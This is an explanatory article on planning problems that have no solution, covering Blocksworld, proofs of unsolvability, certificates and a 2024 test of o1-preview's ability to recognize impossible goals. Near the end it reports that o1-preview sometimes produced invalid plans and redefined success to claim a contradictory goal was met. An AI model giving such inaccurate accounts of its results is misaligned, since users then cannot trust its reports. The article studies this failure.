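# Recognizing unsolvable planning problems as a test for reasoning models

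## What is a planning problem with no solution?

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with choosing actions in advance. Given a starting situation, a list of available actions and a goal, a planner looks for a sequence of actions that achieves the goal. Some planning problems have no such sequence, so the correct answer is that no plan exists. Researchers use these problems to test reasoning models, which are language models trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write out long reasoning before they answer. OpenAI's o1, released in preview in September 2024, was an early example.

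### A problem with three blocks

A planning problem consists of an initial state, a set of actions and a goal. A state is the set of facts that are true at one moment. Each action has preconditions, which are facts that must be true before the action can happen, and effects, which are facts that the action makes true or false. A plan is a sequence of actions. It is valid if every action's preconditions are true when that action happens and the goal is true at the end.

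*Planning Task Shielding* (Pozanco, Totis and colleagues, 2026) describes planning problems in set notation. An action *a* can happen in state *s* if its preconditions hold there, written PRE(*a*) ⊆ *s*. The next state is (*s* \ DEL(*a*)) ∪ ADD(*a*), where DEL(*a*) and ADD(*a*) are the facts that the action removes and adds. A plan solves the problem if the goal is a subset of the final state. The problem is unsolvable if no sequence of actions of any length reaches such a state.

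Researchers usually write such problems in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which Drew McDermott and his colleagues developed in 1998 for an international planning competition. A PDDL description has one part for the general rules (the domain) and another for the initial state and goal of a particular problem.

The standard teaching example is Blocksworld, in which a single hand rearranges blocks on a table. A block is clear if nothing lies on it and the hand is not holding it. The domain has four actions, given here as they appear in the PDDL file that Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, used to test o1:

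| Action | Preconditions | Becomes true | Becomes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up *x* | *x* is clear; *x* is on the table; hand is empty | hand holds *x* | all three preconditions |
| Put down *x* | hand holds *x* | *x* is on the table; *x* is clear; hand is empty | hand holds *x* |
| Stack *x* on *y* | hand holds *x*; *y* is clear | *x* is on *y*; *x* is clear; hand is empty | hand holds *x*; *y* is clear |
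| Unstack *x* from *y* | *x* is on *y*; *x* is clear; hand is empty | hand holds *x*; *y* is clear | all three preconditions |

Take three blocks. C sits on A, while A and B stand on the table, and the goal is to have A on B. Four actions are enough:

1. Unstack C from A. C is clear and the hand is empty, so the rules allow it. The hand now holds C, and A is clear.
2. Put down C. The hand is empty again.
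3. Pick up A, which has been clear since the first step.
4. Stack A on B. B has been clear all along, so the action is legal, and the goal is now true.

A plan that began by picking up A would be invalid because C is on top of it. A plan that stopped after the third step would also be invalid because, although all its actions are legal, it ends with A in the hand.

### One condition too many

The problem becomes unsolvable if the goal requires B on A as well as A on B, written in PDDL as `(and (on a b) (on b a))`. The file is still well formed, and each condition is easy to achieve by itself, but meeting both would require a cycle, with each block on top of the other.

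No sequence of moves can put A on B and B on A at the same time. Suppose A is already on B. The only action that can put B on A is stacking it there, and the hand must be holding B to do that. But the hand can lift only a clear block, and B is not clear while A is on it. B can become clear again only if the hand removes A, which makes "A is on B" false, or releases B, which it would first have to be holding. So B cannot go onto A while A is on B. The same argument with the letters exchanged covers the case where B goes onto A first, and no single action creates both facts at once.

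Trying plans one at a time cannot prove that this problem is unsolvable. The hand can pick up C and put it down again any number of times, so there are infinitely many plans to try. A proof has to rule them all out together, either by an argument like the one above or by a complete search of the reachable states.

Valmeekam and colleagues made 100 unsolvable problems this way to test o1. They took solvable problems with three to five blocks and added one more "*x* is on *y*" condition to each goal. One of the resulting problems starts with a tower that has *a* on *b*, *b* on *c* and *c* on *d*. Its goal is to have *c* on *d*, which is already true at the start, and *d* on *c*.

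Blocksworld is a special case, though. From any ordinary starting position, the hand can take every tower apart and build any possible arrangement, so, as *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) points out, some path always leads to the goal. A Blocksworld problem with a legal starting position can therefore be unsolvable only if its goal describes an impossible arrangement, which a careful reader can spot without planning.

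In other domains, the reason a problem is unsolvable can be harder to see. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) presents ten unsolvable tasks made by slightly changing solvable ones. In one, a delivery problem loses the only truck in the destination city. In another, a server has less capacity than the load it must absorb. In a third, a robot starts with neither gripper free and neither holding a ball, so it can never pick one up. The goals sound reasonable, and one has to check what the actions require to notice that a truck, enough capacity or a free gripper is missing. A model that recognizes that cyclic towers are impossible might still miss all three problems.

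### PlanBench and the obfuscated versions

Many of the Blocksworld problems in this literature come from PlanBench (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022), a collection of about 26,250 prompts for testing language models on planning. It covers Blocksworld and Logistics, a domain of packages, trucks and aeroplanes, and has eight kinds of task, including producing a plan, checking one and replanning when something unexpected happens. None of these tasks involves deciding whether a plan exists, so the 2024 test of o1 needed new problems.

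PlanBench also contains obfuscated versions, in which misleading words or random strings replace the names of actions, objects and facts. For example, "pick up" becomes "attack", "the hand is empty" becomes "harmony", and "*a* is on *b*" becomes "object *a* craves object *b*". The ordinary and obfuscated versions are the same problem for a classical planner, a program that searches for a plan using only the PDDL description. But the new names did affect language models. In 2023, GPT-4 solved 34% of the 600 ordinary Blocksworld problems and 4% of those with misleading names.

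Obfuscation is also useful for unsolvable problems. Two blocks cannot rest on each other, and a model can learn that from its training text without looking at the problem's rules. When "rest on" is renamed "crave", that knowledge no longer helps, because in ordinary English two objects can crave each other. The model has to work out the impossibility from the preconditions and effects of the actions.

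### Scoring the answers

Researchers score a plan with a validator, a program that executes the plan one step at a time from the initial state. VAL, the validator behind PlanBench, reports the first step that fails and its unmet preconditions. Suppose a model answers the cyclic goal with the four steps above, followed by "pick up B, stack B on A". VAL would stop at "pick up B" because B is not clear.

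A model can answer a planning problem in four main ways, and what each answer is worth depends on whether the problem has a solution:

| Response | Solvable problem | Unsolvable problem |
|---|---|---|
| Valid plan | Correct | Cannot occur |
| Invalid plan | Wrong | Missed detection |
| Empty plan | Wrong, unless the goal is already true | Missed detection |
| "No plan exists" | False alarm | Detection |

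A detection is a statement that an unsolvable problem has no solution. Any other response to an unsolvable problem, including a claim of success, is a missed detection. A false alarm is a statement that a solvable problem has no solution. A faulty plan for a solvable problem is a mistake, but not a false alarm.

Valmeekam and colleagues count an empty plan as a wrong answer rather than as an admission that no plan exists. The definitions support this, because a plan with no steps amounts to the claim that the goal is already true. Terms vary between papers. Valmeekam and colleagues call detections "true negatives" and false alarms "false negatives", while Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues call a false alarm a "false abstention".

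The detection rate is the number of detections divided by the number of unsolvable problems, and the false-alarm rate is the number of false alarms divided by the number of solvable ones. It is easy to get a perfect score on either rate alone. Suppose a test has 100 unsolvable problems and 600 solvable ones, the sizes Valmeekam and colleagues used. A program that always prints "no plan exists" has a detection rate of 100% without any ability to plan, but its false-alarm rate is also 100%. A program that never prints "no plan exists" has a false-alarm rate of zero. If it also solves every solvable problem, its overall accuracy is 86% (600 out of 700), even though it misses every unsolvable one.

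### Unsolvable, underspecified and too hard

People use "unsolvable" for at least two other situations, and the right response is different in each.

Sometimes the description leaves out a fact that the plan depends on. Suppose the three-block problem left out whether C sits on A or on B. A plan exists either way, but the first step is to unstack C from A in one case and from B in the other. Such a problem is underspecified, and the right response is to ask for the missing fact. Li and colleagues built Blocksworld problems of this type, in which a model must choose the one question whose answer determines the shortest plan, or say that it doesn't need to ask anything. This appears to be a separate skill from planning. Even on problems whose complete version a model could solve, the best score among the models compared was 54%, from an early-2025 version of Gemini.

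In other cases the problem is complete and has a solution, but the model cannot find it. In 2024, o1-preview solved 98% of PlanBench's small Blocksworld problems but only 24% of 110 larger ones, all of which had valid plans of 20 steps or more. An honest response to such a problem is "I could not find a plan", a much weaker statement than "no plan exists". Planning software distinguishes the two. The documentation page *Exit Codes* lists one code for a task that is provably unsolvable and another for a search that ended without finding a solution.

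*Learning the Boundary of Solvability* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that language models often mistake a contradictory problem for a difficult one and invent an answer. Its training method therefore uses one tag for problems that contain a contradiction and another for problems beyond the model's capacity.

Some papers use these terms less carefully. *Stop Before You Fail* (2025) applies "unsolvable" to coding questions that are beyond a model's abilities. *More Capable, Less Faithful* (2026), on mathematics problems, has an annotator put "impossible" and "lacks sufficient information" under a single label. Percentages from either paper measure something other than the detection rate defined above, so they are not directly comparable with it.

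### When "no plan exists" is the answer people want

In computer security, unlike most uses of planning, an unsolvable problem can be the desired result. An analyst can describe a network as a planning problem from the attacker's side. The initial state records what an outsider can reach, and each known exploit is an action. Its preconditions might be access to one machine and a flawed program on a second, and its effect would be control of the second machine. The goal is something the owner wants to prevent, such as control of the payroll database, so a valid plan is a working attack. *Fast Detection of Unsolvable Planning Instances Using Local Consistency* explains that in penetration testing, a system counts as safe if there is no plan for intrusion. Valmeekam and colleagues give the same use as a reason to test models on unsolvable problems.

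Pozanco and colleagues work through a smaller case, an office procedure in which no application should ever be both escalated for review and approved. Starting from an application with all its documents and a client who raises concerns, a plan can reach the forbidden state by submitting the application, escalating it, and approving it directly, so the procedure has a flaw. One repair they suggest is to make "the client is safe" a precondition of direct approval. They also warn that a local repair can open a new route to the forbidden state elsewhere, so a repair must make the whole problem unsolvable, not just block the one plan that was found.

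Any such guarantee covers only the actions in the description, so an exploit that nobody has listed remains possible. Within that limit, the two kinds of error have very different consequences. If a model proposes an attack on a network that is safe, a validator will show where the attack fails, and an analyst has lost some time. The opposite error, called a "false alarm", is to state that no attack exists when one does. The name is misleading here, because the error gives false reassurance. A validator then has no plan to check, and the network may go into service with the vulnerability unfixed.

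## How can anyone prove that no plan exists?

One valid plan proves that a planning problem has a solution, and a validator can check that plan regardless of its source. A proof that no plan exists has to rule out every possible plan. As Röger noted in *Towards Certified Unsolvability in Classical Planning* (2017), planning researchers long had tools for checking plans but none for checking a planner's report that a problem is unsolvable.

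### How hard the question is

A problem with *n* facts, each true or false, has 2ⁿ possible states. The shortest plan never visits the same state twice, so it has fewer than 2ⁿ actions. A computer can therefore always determine in principle whether a plan exists, but 100 facts allow about 10³⁰ states, too many to check one by one.

*The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (Bylander, 1994) proved that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete for STRIPS, the basic form of planning in which preconditions and effects are simple lists of facts. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows at most polynomially with the size of the input, however long it takes. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in the class.

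The program needs little memory because it repeatedly halves the problem. To check whether a plan of at most *N* actions leads from one state to another, it tries every state as a midpoint and checks each half the same way, with a limit of *N*/2 actions. With 100 facts, the halving goes about 100 levels deep, and the program stores only a few states per level, so a few kilobytes are enough. But the program takes far too long to be practical, and if no plan exists, it leaves no record that anyone could check.

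Planning stays PSPACE-complete even if every action has at most two preconditions and two effects. If the limit is one of each, nobody knows whether the problem is NP-complete, according to Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026) in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS^1_1*.

Bylander's result also limits how short proofs can be. If every unsolvable problem had a proof of polynomial length that a program could check in polynomial time, NP would equal PSPACE, which hardly any complexity theorist believes. So some unsolvable problems almost certainly have no short proof. Similarly, some solvable problems have only exponentially long plans.

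Blocksworld is much easier than planning in general. Bylander observes that taking every tower apart and rebuilding from the table up needs only polynomial time. To decide whether a plan exists, a program only has to check that the goal has no block directly on two others, no two blocks directly on the same one, and no cycles. Finding the shortest plan is NP-hard, but this check doesn't require finding it. The general difficulty of planning therefore cannot explain why a model fails to recognize an unsolvable Blocksworld problem.

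### Searching every reachable state

The most direct proof is to list every state that the actions can produce. Take two jugs that hold six and four litres. Both start empty, and the goal is to have exactly three litres in the larger one. There are six actions: fill either jug, empty either jug, or pour one into the other until the first is empty or the second is full. A search that works outward from the start finds these states:

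| Actions needed | New states (litres in large jug, litres in small jug) |
|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) |
| 1 | (6, 0), (0, 4) |
| 2 | (6, 4), (2, 4), (4, 0) |
| 3 | (2, 0), (4, 4) |
| 4 | (0, 2), (6, 2) |
| 5 | none |

The fifth round adds no new states, so no later round can either. The jugs can reach ten states, none of which has three litres in the larger jug, so the problem is unsolvable. If the search had stopped after the third round for lack of time, it would not have proved this.

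### Invariants

Listing states soon takes a lot of computation. A sliding-tile puzzle with eight tiles in a 3 × 3 frame has 181,440 reachable arrangements, and the version with fifteen tiles has about ten trillion. But one can prove some of these puzzles unsolvable without listing any arrangements by finding an invariant, which is a property that the initial state has, that no action can remove, and that the goal lacks.

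Suppose the eight tiles are in order except that 7 and 8 have changed places, with the gap in the bottom right corner, and the goal is to put them in order. Read the tiles row by row, skipping the gap, and count the pairs in which the larger number comes first. At the start there is one such pair, 8 before 7. Sliding a tile sideways does not change the reading order. Sliding it up or down moves it past exactly two other tiles, so the count changes by two or stays the same. The count starts odd and therefore stays odd, so no sequence of moves can reach the goal, where the count is zero, an even number.

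This argument is quick to check, but someone has to think of it first. Planners can find certain simpler invariants automatically. *Certifying Planning Systems* (Eriksson, 2019) describes a method that gives each fact a numerical score so that no action can raise a state's total and every goal state has a higher total than the initial state.

### Making the problem easier

A planner can also make the problem easier and show that even the easier version has no solution. One way is to ignore everything that actions make false. In Röger's example, a truck that drives from A to B is then at both A and B. Facts only accumulate, so the planner can stop once a round of actions adds no new fact. Any plan for the real problem would also work in the easier version, because extra facts never block an action whose preconditions only require facts to be true. So if the goal can't be reached in the easier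 version, the real problem is unsolvable.

For example, a courier at a depot has to take a parcel to an island. The only boat is moored at the island, and it cannot sail without the courier on board. In the first round, the courier can pick up the parcel or drive to the harbour. In the second, the parcel can be at the harbour too. The third round adds nothing, because the courier needs the boat at the harbour to reach the island, but must already be on the island to sail the boat to the harbour.

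This test, called relaxed reachability, is fast but misses many unsolvable problems. It cannot show that the cyclic Blocksworld goal from the three-block example is unreachable. If no fact ever becomes false, B is still clear after A is stacked on it, so the hand can pick up B and stack it on A, which makes both goal conditions true. A stronger version tracks which *pairs* of facts can be true together, and the pair "A on B" and "B on A" never appears. Röger describes planners that keep strengthening such a test until it shows that no plan exists from the initial state.

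The other common simplification is abstraction, which leaves out part of the description. Suppose a van must deliver ten parcels to a town one road north of its depot and ten to a town one road south. It has fuel for two roads, but visiting both towns takes three. Relaxed reachability can't detect this because fuel never runs out in the relaxed problem. A full search would involve about ten trillion combinations of van position, fuel level and parcel positions. Keeping only one parcel for each town leaves 144 combinations, and a search of those finds no plan. The original problem therefore has no plan either, because deleting the other eighteen parcels from a plan for all twenty would leave a plan for these two.

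The choice of what to forget matters. If the small problem keeps two parcels for the *northern* town, it has a solution, but that doesn't show whether the large problem has one.

Planners often use these tests during a search instead of on the whole problem. *Fast Downward Dead-End Pattern Database* (Pommerening and Seipp, 2016) describes a planner that discards a state as soon as an abstraction shows that the goal cannot be reached from it. If the search then runs out of states to explore, the problem is unsolvable.

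### Certificates

This leaves the user trusting the planner. *Certified Unsolvability in Classical Planning* (Eriksson, Röger and Helmert, 2020) gives the example of an internet provider that wants to build antenna towers. The supplier insists on a minimum number, citing software that reports "unsolvable" for anything less. The provider can take the supplier's word or ask for a proof.

Three years earlier, Eriksson, Röger and Helmert (2017), in *Unsolvability Certificates for Classical Planning*, had worked out what such a proof could look like. Their certificate is a set of states *S* that meets three conditions:

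1. *S* contains the initial state.
2. *S* contains no goal state.
3. Every action that is possible in a state of *S* leads to a state of *S*.

A plan would have to start inside *S* and end outside it, but under the third condition no action can lead out of *S*. Conversely, every unsolvable problem has a certificate, since the set of all states reachable from the initial state meets the conditions.

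For the jugs, let *S* contain every state in which both jugs hold an even number of litres. The starting state is in *S* because both jugs are empty, and no goal state is in *S* because the goal requires three litres. Filling a jug leaves six or four litres in it, and emptying it leaves none. Pouring moves either everything in the first jug or just enough to fill the second, and both amounts are even. So none of the six actions leads out of *S*, and the certificate is correct.

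This *S* has twelve states, two more than the jugs can reach. The extra states, (2, 2) and (4, 2), don't invalidate the proof. Allowing unreachable states keeps many certificates short. For example, "both amounts are even" is easier to write down and check than a list of states. The other methods produce certificates in the same way. For the courier, *S* contains every state in which neither the courier nor the parcel is on the island and the boat is not at the harbour.

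For large problems, a logical formula describes the set, and the checker tests separately whether each action can lead out of the set. The formula's size can depend heavily on its type. Eriksson's thesis gives the example of a formula that is true when an odd number of *n* facts hold. It needs 2*n* + 1 nodes as a binary decision diagram (a compressed decision tree), but grows exponentially when written as a list of "this or that" conditions that must all hold.

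Eriksson and colleagues extended Fast Downward, a classical planner, to produce certificates that no plan exists, and ran it on 702 unsolvable problems. One version used relaxed reachability to rule out states, and the other used abstraction. The planner had 30 minutes per problem, and a separate checker had four hours to verify each certificate.

| Method | Proved unsolvable by the ordinary planner | Proved with a certificate | Certificate verified |
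|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed reachability | 212 | 136 | 123 |
| Abstraction | 223 | 191 | 155 |

The checker never rejected a certificate as wrong; when it failed to verify one, it had run out of time or memory. The first column shows that the two versions of the ordinary planner, which produced no certificates, each settled less than a third of the problems. A classical planner is reliable when it reports a proof, but it often fails to find one.

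Later work extended the method. A single set is a poor fit for a planner that rules out different states for different reasons, so Eriksson's thesis also presents a proof system in which the planner marks groups of states as dead, one after another, until the initial state is among them. *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (2025) adapts certificates to show that no plan costs less than a given amount. *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* (2025) covers problems whose actions take time. Checkers can have bugs too. Eriksson reports that when Abdulaziz and Lammich built a formally verified plan validator in 2018, they found rare errors even in the existing validator VAL.

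### The 2016 competition

Planning competitions up to 2014 used almost only solvable problems, and the few unsolvable ones were mostly accidents. *Unplannability IPC Track* (Muise and Lipovetzky, 2015) proposed a track for unsolvable problems, and the first Unsolvability International Planning Competition took place in 2016. Planners had 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory per problem and answered "solvable", "unsolvable" or "unknown".

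The organisers had to stop planners from guessing, so they mixed in solvable problems, some of them hard, and asked for problem sets whose wording didn't give the answer away. Only correct "unsolvable" answers earned points. If a planner called even one solvable problem unsolvable, which the rules call a "false positive", it was disqualified from that whole domain. Planners didn't have to supply proofs, but in the same year the competitions for SAT solvers, which decide whether logical formulas can be true, began to require them in every track.

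Three versions of a planner called Aidos each proved more problems unsolvable than any rival, according to *Fast Downward Aidos* (2020), the page for its published code. In *Fast Downward Aidos* (2016), Seipp, Pommerening and colleagues describe all three as portfolios that combine several existing techniques with three new ones.

### Why problems are unsolvable

Most of the examples so far fall into five groups, though the borders are not sharp:

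| Cause | Example | Easy to see if | Hard to see if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictory goal | A on B and B on A | the wording shows the conflict | it follows only from the rules for the actions |
| Missing resource | No boat at the harbour | nothing could ever supply it | a necessary earlier step uses it up |
| Insufficient capacity | Fuel for two roads when three are needed | one sum is enough | it depends on the best route through many stops |
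| Blocked route | A key locked in the room that it opens | there is one door | many doors and keys depend on each other |
| Hidden invariant | Two tiles swapped | the reader knows the puzzle | someone has to discover the invariant |

Some capacity problems are much harder to prove unsolvable than others. A van with fuel for two roads clearly cannot drive three, but with thirty towns and fuel for sixty roads, it may take an extensive search to determine whether the fuel is enough. The River Crossing puzzles used in later tests of reasoning models are also capacity problems, since their boats are too small for the number of passengers.

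A detection rate therefore depends on the mix of problems in the test. A model might detect 95% of the problems that are easy to recognize as unsolvable and 20% of those that need search. It would score 87.5% on a test with nine easy problems for every hard one, and 27.5% if the proportions were reversed. Classical planners show a similar effect. In the 2017 experiment, the ordinary planner proved 20 of the 25 problems in the "bottleneck" domain unsolvable with relaxed reachability, and 10 with abstraction. In the "over-tpp" domain, it proved 22 of the 55 problems unsolvable with relaxed reachability, and 34 with abstraction.

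### After "no"

Someone whose problem has no solution usually wants to know what to change. Göbelbecker, Keller and colleagues (2010), in *Coming Up with Good Excuses*, came to this question through a household robot. Its camera sometimes failed to detect an object on a table, and if the task needed that object, the planner found no plan because its description of the room was incomplete. The researchers wanted the robot to report what was missing.

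An excuse, in their sense, is a change to the initial state that would make the problem solvable. It must not change the facts that the goal is about, because otherwise the robot could always use the excuse that the goal had not already been achieved. In one of their examples, a robot has to enter room 1, which is locked. The key is in room 2, which is also locked, and the key to room 2 is in room 1. Moving both keys to the robot's room would help, but moving one is enough, so only the smaller change is acceptable. Having door 1 unlocked from the start is also acceptable, but it is not a good excuse, because the robot could unlock the door itself if it had the right key. If several good excuses remain, each changed fact is given a weight, and the excuse with the lowest total weight is chosen.

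Finding an excuse is as hard as planning if the number of new objects the excuse may add is limited. Some problems have no sensible excuse. For example, no legal starting arrangement of blocks leads to a cyclic tower.

Sreedharan, Srivastava and colleagues (2019), in *Why Couldn't You do that?*, try to explain to people why no plan exists, since certificates, they point out, are meant for machines to verify. Their method finds the simplest version of the problem that is still unsolvable. It then takes a slightly simpler version that does have a solution and works out which intermediate steps every plan for it must achieve. The explanation is the first of those steps that becomes impossible when the missing detail is restored. In the van problem, that detail is fuel. Every plan that ignores fuel visits both towns, but once fuel is taken into account, the van can't reach a second town after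 visiting the first, whichever it visits first. In their own example, a user wants one taxi for four people, and the explanation is that new city rules forbid a taxi to carry more than two passengers.

Neither method identifies which repair makes sense in the real world. Caglar, Belhaj and colleagues (2023) note in *Can LLMs Fix Issues with Reasoning Models?* (where "models" means planning descriptions) that many different edits can make an unsolvable problem solvable, and that a search program treats them all as equally good. They tested whether language models, which have learned a lot about everyday life, could pick the more plausible edits.

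## How did o1 do on unsolvable Blocksworld problems?

One puzzle that critics used against language models before o1 has only three blocks. Block C sits on block A, and block B stands by itself on the table. The task is to build a tower with A on B and B on C, without moving C.

This is impossible because the hand must lift A to put it on B, the hand can lift only a clear block, and A cannot become clear unless C moves.

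If C may move, the tower can be built in six actions: unstack C from A, put C down, pick up B, stack B on C, pick up A, and stack A on B. The puzzle has no solution only because it forbids the first action.

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who argued that language models could not plan by themselves, showed the puzzle in a 2024 conference tutorial, *On the role of Large Language Models in Planning*. OpenAI's GPT-4o had got it wrong, and Kambhampati called its mistakes hallucinations of the specification, physics and the goal.

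At least one model of that period, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, correctly answered that the tower was impossible when a user gave it the puzzle in Kambhampati's words. Its explanation, that B could not go on top of C unless C moved, was wrong because the hand can place B on C. The real obstacle is that A is stuck underneath. A test that scores only the verdict would count this answer as correct.

### "Almost always"

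OpenAI released o1-preview and a smaller model, o1-mini, in September 2024. At the launch, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown responded to Kambhampati's puzzle on X, writing that o1 "gets it right almost always". He was referring to that one puzzle and to the full o1, which the public could not yet use.

In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) read the post more broadly, citing it for the claim that o1 can accurately identify unsolvable problems. They tested that claim on o1-preview within about a week of the model's release. A longer version of the paper, with Atharva Gundawar as a fourth author, followed in October.

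### How the test worked

The researchers tested o1-preview on the 100 unsolvable problems described earlier, each with one extra "*x* is on *y*" condition in its goal, and on PlanBench's 600 small solvable problems, which need plans of 2 to 16 steps. They counted how often the model said a problem was impossible. They repeated the test with a version obfuscated by random strings, in which "on" became "b6e9q4r60gagvdcn".

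One extra condition can make a goal impossible in several ways. It can create a cycle, as in the earlier example with *c* and *d*. It can also require one block to be in two places. When decoded, the obfuscated problem in the researchers' appendix has the goal of *a* on *d*, *b* on *a* and *b* on *d*. The only way to get *b* onto *d* is to stack it there, and the hand must be holding *b* to do that. But if *b* is already on *a*, lifting it makes "*b* is on *a*" false.

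In everyday English, someone could argue that this second goal is achievable, because in a tower with *b* at the top, *a* in the middle and *d* at the bottom, *b* is in a sense also on top of *d*. The researchers first wrote the unsolvable problems in English, then switched to PDDL to rule out this reading. In the PDDL file, "*b* is on *d*" becomes true only when the hand stacks *b* directly on *d*.

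A classical planner can search these problems completely in almost no time, because five blocks have only 866 possible states, 501 with the hand empty and 365 with it holding a block.

### What o1-preview answered

| Response | Ordinary Blocksworld | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| Detection (of 100 unsolvable problems) | 27% | 16% |
| Empty plan (of 100 unsolvable problems) | 19% | 5% |
| Full but invalid plan (of 100 unsolvable problems) | 54% | 79% |
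| False alarm (of 600 solvable problems) | 0% | 11.5% |

On ordinary Blocksworld, o1-preview failed to recognize 73 of the 100 unsolvable problems, and in most of those cases it wrote a complete plan that could not work. The same model had solved 587 of the 600 solvable problems, or 97.8%. It could find plans of up to 16 steps, but it often failed to notice that two or three goal conditions contradicted each other.

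Even so, o1-preview's 27% was a change from earlier models, which almost never called any problem impossible, solvable or not. Valmeekam and colleagues therefore left those models out of their results for unsolvable problems. The earlier models were also much weaker at ordinary planning. The best of them, Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.6% of the 600 solvable problems. o1-preview didn't call any of those 600 problems impossible, so its true false-alarm rate on ordinary Blocksworld is very probably below 1%.

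On the obfuscated version, o1-preview called 69 of the 600 solvable problems impossible, a false-alarm rate of 11.5%. It detected 16% of the unsolvable problems, but there were only 100 of these, so the 4.5-percentage-point difference could easily be due to chance. The experiment therefore does not establish that o1-preview could tell solvable from unsolvable problems at all once the names were obfuscated. On ordinary Blocksworld it clearly could to some extent, since it detected 27% of the unsolvable problems with a false-alarm rate of 0%.

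Some of the wrong answers came with arguments. In one case, o1-preview acknowledged that a goal condition was false at the end of its plan, but argued that it should count because it had been true earlier. In another, it claimed that *a* was on *c* because *a* was on *b* and *b* was on *c*, a reading that the switch to PDDL was meant to exclude. Valmeekam and colleagues joked that the model had gone from "hallucinating" to "gaslighting". They don't report how often this happened, so the two cases are anecdotes, but they are informative because in both the model changed the definition of success instead of concluding that the problem was unsolvable.

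### Did the prompt allow "no plan exists"?

The model's instructions, given in the appendix, were to find a plan that satisfies the goal and write it as a sequence of PDDL actions. The prompts end with "Do not provide anything else in your answer." They include no mention that a problem might have no solution, so a model that followed them literally could not have reported that any problem was unsolvable.

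In practice, o1-preview did not always follow formatting instructions, so the researchers had to use another model, GPT-4o-mini, to convert its plans into clean PDDL before checking them. o1-preview also sometimes broke the format to report that a problem was unsolvable. Its answer to the cyclic goal in the appendix, for example, is one sentence stating that no plan exists. The required format evidently didn't prevent such reports, but it may have made them rarer. Running the same 100 problems again with a line such as "if there is no plan, say so" would test this, but Valmeekam and colleagues report no such run.

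This matters most for the empty plans. The researchers count them as wrong, which is correct if they are scored as plans. But if a prompt permits only a list of actions, an empty list is the closest a model can come to answering that no plan exists.

The results on solvable problems somewhat support that second interpretation. Every solvable problem needs at least two actions, so an empty plan would have been a mistake. o1-preview made only 13 mistakes on 600 ordinary Blocksworld problems, so it returned an empty plan for at most about 2% of them, compared with 19% of the unsolvable ones. Something about the impossible goal probably led to the empty plan in at least some of those 19 cases.

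Counting every empty plan as a detection would raise the rate to 46% on ordinary Blocksworld and 21% with random names. Even under this scoring, the most generous available, o1-preview misses more than half of the problems in both versions. The prompt is a weaker explanation for the full plans, because a model that had detected the contradiction could have followed the format without inventing a dozen actions.

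Whether the prompt was unfair depends on what one wants to measure. People who ask for a plan usually assume that one exists and don't invite the model to disagree, so 27% is a reasonable estimate of how often o1-preview would have corrected them when they were wrong. It could probably have recognized more than 27% of impossible goals if asked directly.

### What 100 problems can establish

With 27 detections in 100 problems, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 36%. For the obfuscated version, it runs from about 10% to 24%. These results rule out a detection rate close to "almost always" under these conditions, but they cannot distinguish a rate of one in five from one in three. OpenAI also set o1-preview's temperature, which controls the randomness of its answers, to 1.0 by default, so the same prompt might have produced a detection on one attempt and an invalid plan on the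 next.

The gap between 27% and 16% is weaker evidence than it looks. If the two detection rates were really equal, two samples of 100 would still differ by 11 points or more about 6% of the time. The two versions may also have used different prompts. According to the results table, the ordinary problems were "zero-shot", meaning that the prompt held no worked example, while the obfuscated ones were "one-shot", with one example included. (The appendix labels its obfuscated sample prompt as zero-shot, so one of the two labels seems to be a mistake.)

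On solvable problems with misleading names, o1-preview solved 52.8% without a worked example and 41.6% with one, a drop as large as the gap in question. An example that pairs a problem with its plan might also make a model more likely to answer the next problem with a plan. Random names plausibly made contradictions harder for o1-preview to detect, but this comparison can't separate the effect of the names from that of the example.

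The contrast between 97.8% and 27% has a similar problem. The appendix shows an ordinary solvable problem written in English and an unsolvable one written in PDDL. Valmeekam and colleagues had found that earlier language models planned better from English descriptions than from PDDL. If that was also true of o1-preview, the change of format accounts for part of the drop. It is unlikely to account for most of it, because o1-preview did detect some unsolvable problems, which shows that it could read a PDDL goal, and the goals are only a few lines long.

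A more basic limit is that all 100 problems are unsolvable because their goals are contradictory. This is only one of the five causes described earlier and, in problems this small, one of the easiest to check. None of the problems is unsolvable because of a missing truck, a lack of fuel or a hidden invariant. The researchers also don't break down the results by type of contradiction, so it is unclear whether o1-preview noticed cycles more often than it noticed blocks that had to be in two places. The 27% detection rate applies to small Blocksworld problems with contradictory goals, and the rate could be higher or lower for other kinds of unsolvable problem.

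### Was Brown wrong?

Brown's claim and the experiment differ in almost every respect:

| | Brown's claim | The experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Model | o1 | o1-preview |
| Problems | one puzzle | 100 problems |
| Why there is no plan | a necessary move is forbidden | the goal contradicts itself |
| Language | English | PDDL |
| Request | "can you tell me how" | a list of actions and nothing else |

The last row may matter as much as the first, because "no" is a natural answer to a question that begins with "can you" but not to the experiment's prompt.

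o1 may well have solved Kambhampati's puzzle almost every time, even though o1-preview missed 73% of the experiment's problems. But the experiment contradicts the broader claim that Valmeekam and colleagues drew from the post. A model that could accurately identify unsolvable problems in general would not miss most of the contradictory goals in a domain with five blocks, even with an unhelpful prompt. The full o1 might have done better than the preview. The researchers noticed that the length of o1-preview's reasoning levelled off on longer problems, and they suspected a cap that OpenAI might later lift.

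The journal version of the study does not appear to settle this. *A Systematic Evaluation of the Planning and Scheduling Abilities* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2025) covers o1-preview and o1-mini again and adds DeepSeek R1, an open-weight reasoning model. The abstract reports no results on unsolvable problems for R1 or the full o1.

Models have become much better at planning since then. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, found GPT-5 competitive with LAMA, a strong classical planner, on standard competition problems. However, they tested only whether models could produce plans, and a model can do that very well on small problems and still fail to recognize most unsolvable ones, as o1-preview did.

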